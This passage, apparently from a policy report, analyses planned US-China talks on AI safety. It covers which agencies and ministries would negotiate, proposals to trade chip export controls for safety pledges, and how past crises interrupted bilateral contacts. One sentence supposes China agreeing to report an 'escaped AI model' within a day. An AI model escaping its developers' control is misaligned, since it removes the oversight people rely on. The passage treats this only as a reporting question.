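The government also has a blunter power. Later that month it used export control law against Anthropic's strongest models, so Washington can evidently stop a release when it wants to. But that law exists to keep technology away from countries such as China, so it would be awkward to offer Beijing its use as a safety measure.

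The other relevant agencies each hold a piece:

- **The NSA** knows a great deal about AI and cyberattacks. It is also an intelligence agency whose director commands the military's cyber forces, so Asia Society doubts that it belongs in the early sessions. Chinese experts who fear that joint testing is a cover for spying would surely agree.
- **The Energy Department** has nuclear specialists who have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024. With Anthropic, they developed software that detects dangerous nuclear questions. Asia Society thinks nuclear and biological misuse could be an easier first subject for technical exchange than cyberattacks, on which accusations of Chinese hacking have made the two sides wary.
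- **The State Department** has an arms control bureau responsible for escalation risks and emerging technology. It would be the natural lead for talks on AI in nuclear command, but much less so for talks on testing commercial products.

CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but its position is the least settled. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, came from the Energy Department and resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would stand in. In November CAISI still had no permanent head.

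The centre has also changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which fits Trump's vocabulary. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its test reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The pause cannot have been complete, because CAISI's findings on the Chinese model Kimi K3, released in July, became public. If the centre publishes the failings of Chinese models but not those of American ones, Chinese testers will find it harder to treat it as a scientific colleague.

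CAISI's staff have moved closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan for three senior officials to report to Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. This could narrow the gap Asia Society described by bringing testers closer to decision-makers. Critics fear that it will also let politicians alter or mute the findings, and a counterpart in Beijing would have the same doubt.

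Asia Society hoped in the summer that Trump would appoint somebody to bring the agencies together. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Bessent and Vice President JD Vance are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

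This group is the closest Washington has to a single body in charge of AI policy. But Trump defined its task as keeping America ahead and dealing with companies and the public, and his announcement did not assign it the China talks. He named nobody from CAISI as a member. Clayton, a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, could settle disputes between agencies, but he is the head of American intelligence, and Beijing is unlikely to be comfortable discussing its companies' weaknesses with him. Bessent is still the most likely person to lead the talks, and his seat in the group gives him a way to get other departments to act on any agreement he reaches.

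### Beijing's divided ministries

Xi has spread responsibility for AI among several senior leaders and ministries. Asia Society argues that he did so deliberately, so that no single chain of command controls AI.

| Body | What it controls | What limits it as a negotiator |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration (CAC) | Security assessments and registration of generative AI services | Its main concerns are online content and data |
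| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards | It is there to help the industry grow |
| Ministry of Commerce | Export controls and trade measures | Higher-ranking bodies can take over sensitive cases |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | China's position in international AI talks | It lacks technical staff, rank and budget |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning, investment and computing infrastructure | It has little to do with the safety of models |
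| Ministries of State Security and Public Security | Intelligence, and the policing of networks and cybercrime | They are powerful but seldom appear in talks |

A company must pass the Cyberspace Administration's checks before offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public. No American agency has a general power to hold a model back, though the US government has experienced testers. Chinese officials built their checks largely around content, and China has no government body that specializes in severe risks. With Xi's backing, a Chinese negotiator could promise more than an American one, but would find it harder to say which models the promise covered.

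He Lifeng, who led for China in New York, would also need the agreement of officials who were not there. He oversees finance and trade with the United States and has allies in the planning commission, but another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees science and technology policy. The Cyberspace Administration answers to a Party commission on which Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, holds a post. The armed forces follow commercial AI through a separate system. If He Lifeng agreed that China would report an escaped AI model within a day, other officials would have to make companies report it to them first.

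It has also been unclear from outside which ministry speaks for China. The commerce ministry announced the New York session, but the foreign ministry has answered most questions about the dialogue since then. The foreign ministry relies on outside experts for technical advice, especially those at the Tsinghua institute led by Xue Lan. Asia Society suggests watching for Zeng Yi, who runs a safety institute under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, because his presence in a delegation would signal that Beijing wanted a technical conversation.

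### An agency and a network

The Chinese body usually described as CAISI's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 around the time of the AI summit in Paris. It represents China abroad much as national safety institutes represent other countries, but it is a network of existing institutions. Its members include Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of AI, Tsinghua's governance institute and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. CnAISDA doesn't test models itself, but some of its members do.

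If the White House allowed it, CAISI could commit its own staff to regular meetings, compare methods with foreign testers and confirm a flaw in a published Chinese model. It has voluntary agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI. CAISI could not give a company's confidential results to China, reveal the NSA's classified threshold or promise that any model would stay unreleased.

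CnAISDA could bring Chinese experts together, circulate a shared test procedure and suggest which member should carry it out, but it could not order a member to take part, let alone DeepSeek or Alibaba. Its signature would not commit the Chinese government unless a ministry endorsed it.

The two bodies have little experience working together. Asia Society writes that American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even at conferences both attended. CAISI's close ties to American companies give it the access that good testing requires, but they also reinforce Beijing's belief that those companies are becoming part of the American security state. When Chinese researchers say that nobody can assess a model without access to it, people in Washington tend to take this as a request for American technology.

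### Putting both kinds of people in the room

MacCarthy and Schonander want each country to pair senior officials with technical experts from the relevant agencies. In July they reported a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, and advised Washington to match the political rank of whomever Beijing sent. They quoted Paul Triolo, who thought Cai's authority would help only if both sides also brought people who understood cyber operations and AI laboratories. Beijing sent He Lifeng instead.

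The drawback of matching rank is that more senior leaders can meet less often and are more likely to spend the time on trade. The senior officials could instead meet twice a year to approve a list of questions for a technical group to work on every month. The group would need written permission to exchange specified kinds of information without asking a minister each time. Otherwise the Chinese experts would have to repeat prepared positions, as American negotiators complain the diplomats did.

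Each government would also have to name a technical counterpart. The obvious American choices are CAISI for testing methods and the Energy Department's specialists for nuclear subjects. Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push Beijing to concentrate testing in a few CnAISDA members and give them more authority. Shanghai AI Lab has published the most relevant tests, while CAICT has closer ties to a ministry, so China might reasonably name both. The Beijing Academy of AI would be a poor choice while it remains on the US Entity List.

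Company experts know the most about frontier models, but the official talks have no formal place for them. Singer proposes that Washington consult them about what it can safely share. Asia Society recommends that the government take advice from the laboratories and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. The companies could brief the delegation beforehand and send engineers to sessions on methods they know well. The companies should not decide what their government discloses, because a company embarrassed by an accident would want "incident" defined to exclude it.

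Washington has made it harder to find people who can speak for it on AI. Burns lost his job at CAISI because he had worked for the company that built Mythos, and Chhabra, who led the American team in Geneva, later joined the same company. If the government disqualifies people for such experience, it will have few left who understand the models and can negotiate. It could instead require officials to give up shares and stay out of decisions about a former employer, as it does in other industries.

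Asia Society expects a working arrangement to take at least one to two years. Geopolitechs also reports Chinese doubts about whether Congress or the next president would honour anything this administration agrees to, and the end of the Geneva channel gives Beijing a recent example. Neither Bessent nor Clayton can reassure Beijing about this, because both will probably leave with Trump. Career staff at CAISI and the national laboratories could at least keep meeting their counterparts after January 2029, if the next president lets them.

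## Whether safety can be kept apart from chips and political crises

A change of president could end the talks, but a dispute over chips or a crisis over Taiwan could stop them while Trump is still in office. A few analysts would make chips part of a deal on AI safety, but most supporters of talks want the two handled separately.

### Chips for safety

In a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would loosen its export controls on advanced AI chips, and China would promise stronger safety measures in return. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants Washington to consider such a deal. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and says they did not stop China from building powerful AI, Domino Theory reports. He models the deal on the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, according to The Wire China.

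The case for the trade is that an agreement lasts only while each side would lose something by leaving it. Safety rules slow Chinese companies down, and much of the benefit goes to other countries. A steady supply of chips would give Beijing something to lose, because Washington could cut it off. Brundage and Werner think the controls have slowed China's progress but can only postpone its catching up. If they are right, the controls lose value as a bargaining tool every year, and Washington should make any trade soon.

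The US government has already made exceptions to its chip export controls for money. In August 2025, Trump let Nvidia and AMD sell some advanced chips to China in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. Fortune (2025) reported that Bessent called the deal a "beta test" and asked, "why not expand it?" Mallaby could fairly ask why the US should concede less for a safety promise than for a share of Nvidia's sales.

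Sheehan answers that safety is a constantly changing problem that a government has to want to solve. He writes that precautions taken as a "half-hearted concession" will not work, and that the Americans should walk away if chips are all that Chinese officials want. A government that tests models only to get chips could choose tests that every model passes, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

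Beijing could also undo its side of the trade more easily than Washington could. Once 100,000 chips are running in a Chinese data centre, Beijing keeps them even if it later drops its promises. Washington could reduce this problem by delivering the chips in instalments, or by letting Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, which it could cut off. But the chips would still help a rival build stronger models, and if Chinese companies published the weights, everybody would have those models.

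Even if Beijing kept its word, a bargain might delay precautions that China would otherwise take. Beijing is already planning to make companies keep their most capable models closed. If it thought Washington would trade chips for that step, it would have a reason to wait for an offer.

Many supporters of talks therefore reject the trade. Singer wants the United States to turn the trade down in 2026, as it did in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander would put any discussion of export controls in a separate forum. McGuire wants much tighter controls and agrees that such controls would not rule out cooperation on safety.

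### What happened to the licensed chips

The chip sales of 2026 show how much Beijing would accept in such a bargain. In January the United States began case-by-case reviews of applications to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. About ten Chinese companies had licences around the time of the May summit, where chip controls reportedly did not come up.

Reports differ on whether any chips arrived, mostly because they date from different months. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, said that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August, ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case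 import licenses*).

Sales then grew and stopped. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She said Nvidia was no longer shipping them but did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Another 600,000 or so were stored in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. If the $2.4 billion covered all 600,000, each chip would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the H200's price, so Nvidia's figure presumably leaves out most of the stored chips.

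Some chips shipped, but Beijing kept most of the rest out. It wants to depend less on American technology, even though Chinese companies need more computing power. This complicates Mallaby's proposal. If Beijing will not let companies buy many H200s, Washington would have to offer a better chip. That would raise stronger objections in Congress, where some members already want to review each licence.

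### New controls three days before Shenzhen

On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a US licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because Washington fears smugglers will divert them from those countries. The rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies.

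China's foreign ministry condemned the rule the next day and promised any necessary countermeasures, but the summit went ahead. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that, by China's account, the two presidents pledged more cooperation on AI. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them. They made no breakthrough on chips, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

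Beijing had been similarly flexible before the New York session. On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to state media, posted conditions for any "substantive" talks. The United States first had to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The second condition was that the participants jointly distinguish real security threats from "mere technological competition", which would probably have brought export controls into the discussion. The session took place three weeks later, with no public sign that Washington had met either condition. Xi asked for looser chip controls that same week and did not get them, but still agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel.

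The main reason to doubt that safety can be kept apart from chips and political crises is that the November session did not take place. Beijing may have postponed it to protest the new rule without spoiling the summit. Nobody has published evidence that it did, and the session might have been delayed for more routine reasons.

Diplomacy can also affect chip restrictions. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Opponents of talks fear this kind of softening. But Trump was speaking about the whole relationship, and the AI dialogue is a small part of it.

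### The same officials for trade and safety

The New York session on AI was part of the eighth round of trade consultations, which also covered tariff cuts and an extension of the trade truce, Global Times reports. Bessent leads the American side on AI safety and negotiates the truce. China objects to the November chip rule, which his Treasury Department wrote with the National Security Council, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026).

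Handling AI safety in the economic channel has advantages. Bessent and He Lifeng meet often and can take a problem to their presidents, and neither wants the truce to fail. But Kimmel advises leaving export controls to the economic channels that already deal with them, which doesn't keep them separate from AI safety when both are in the same channel. He Lifeng could offer faster incident reporting in return for a longer truce or a softer chip rule without either side describing it as a trade of chips for safety.

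The AI talks also depend on the trade calendar. In September the two governments extended the truce by only two months and left technology restrictions for the next round, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). The extension ends on 10 January 2027. In Shenzhen the presidents agreed to maintain the truce, but if it collapses, the AI dialogue will lose the meetings where it has taken place. The governments could lower this risk by giving their technical experts a separate schedule and written instructions to meet even if the tariff talks stop.

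The relationship between the two presidents protects the talks for now. China Money Network reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would "never have a problem" while both were in charge. Earlier presidents also got on reasonably well until problems arose.

### What earlier crises interrupted

Kimmel names three crises that led to a major pullback in contacts. American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. In August 2022 US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. The table gives the approximate time from each event to the next formal meeting or call, unless noted.

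| Crisis | What stopped, and for how long | What continued or soon resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | China halted senior defence talks (8 months), arms control talks (14 months) and the human rights dialogue (over 2 years) | Talks on compensation; talks on China's entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO) resumed after 4 months |
| EP-3 collision, 2001 | The United States cut most military contacts; senior defence talks resumed after 20 months | WTO talks; the two sides held a special meeting on safety at sea and in the air after 5 months |
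| Pelosi's visit, 2022 | China halted climate talks (the presidents agreed to resume them after 3 months), defence policy talks (17 months), maritime safety talks (20 months) and calls between regional commanders (25 months) | Trade; negotiations over inspections of Chinese companies' auditors |

In 2022 China also suspended cooperation on illegal drugs, cross-border crime and the return of illegal migrants. The United States badly wanted all three, which helps explain why China chose them. A government that suspends talks usually wants to punish the other side, so it looks for a channel that the other side values more than it does.

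On 26 August 2022, three weeks after China announced its suspensions, Chinese regulators signed an agreement that let American inspectors examine the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. Without it, American exchanges might have had to expel around 200 companies. The inspectors began work in Hong Kong the following month. Beijing had resisted such inspections for years on grounds of secrecy and sovereignty, but it allowed them during one of the worst periods in the relationship because refusing would have hurt Chinese companies.

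### Why some contacts lasted

Benefit to both sides seems to explain why some talks survive political crises better than the other likely causes do, provided the government tempted to walk out would soon feel the loss. The WTO talks fit this well, since China badly wanted to join. Climate talks also benefit both countries, but a pause of a few months did neither any visible harm, so Beijing had little to lose by suspending them.

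Technical content gave talks little protection from political crises. China cancelled the maritime safety meetings even though officers used them to discuss how to avoid collisions. The cooperation between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories in the 1990s was technical and fairly quiet, but the accusations of spying ended it.

A low profile helps talks survive political crises, because cancelling a meeting that few people know about sends no message. American and Chinese scientists began an unofficial dialogue on arms control in 1988 and were still working together in 2008, when they published a joint glossary of nuclear terms. The Brookings dialogue with Tsinghua has continued through Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and the balloon incident.

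Separate funding mainly protects a channel from politicians at home. Since 2011, Congress has barred NASA from spending money on joint projects with China without special approval, a restriction it imposed without a crisis to prompt it. A privately funded dialogue avoids that risk, though a government can still stop its own citizens from attending.

These are only a few cases, and many of the contacts that lasted had more than one advantage. Quiet dialogues that failed may also have left no public record, which would make a low profile look more useful than it is.

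### Preparing AI talks for a break

The official AI dialogue would be an attractive target in a crisis. Two presidents announced it, and Bessent has described it as a major achievement, so suspending it would make headlines and embarrass Washington. If the suspension lasted as long as the break in maritime safety talks, it would last 20 months. AI can change a lot in that time. In April 2025, 20 months before December 2026, Anthropic was still a year away from announcing Mythos.

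China might suspend talks even without a crisis. In July 2024 it suspended talks on arms control and non-proliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan. But four months later Xi agreed to the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, so Beijing can evidently make exceptions to a suspension when it sees a reason to.

The incident channel has a better chance of surviving, because a government that closed it would stop receiving warnings about attacks on its own networks. The two governments could improve that chance by writing into the channel's terms that it stays open when other talks stop. Beijing could ignore that term, as it ignored the defence minister's call in 2023, but it would then be breaking a specific promise. Staff outside the trade delegations should run the channel, so that it keeps operating if the delegations walk out over tariffs.

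Repairs to open-source software could continue even if the two governments were not speaking at all.

Expert meetings would probably outlast the official dialogue, especially if private donors pay for them and the participants do not publicize every session. They are most vulnerable to limits on travel, because Chinese scholars at state institutions need permission to go abroad and either government can tell officials not to attend a Track 1.5 meeting. Organizers can plan for this by choosing a third country for meetings and keeping a secure way to meet online. During a long break, they could also keep the draft alert forms and test procedures up to date so that officials would have current versions when they returned.
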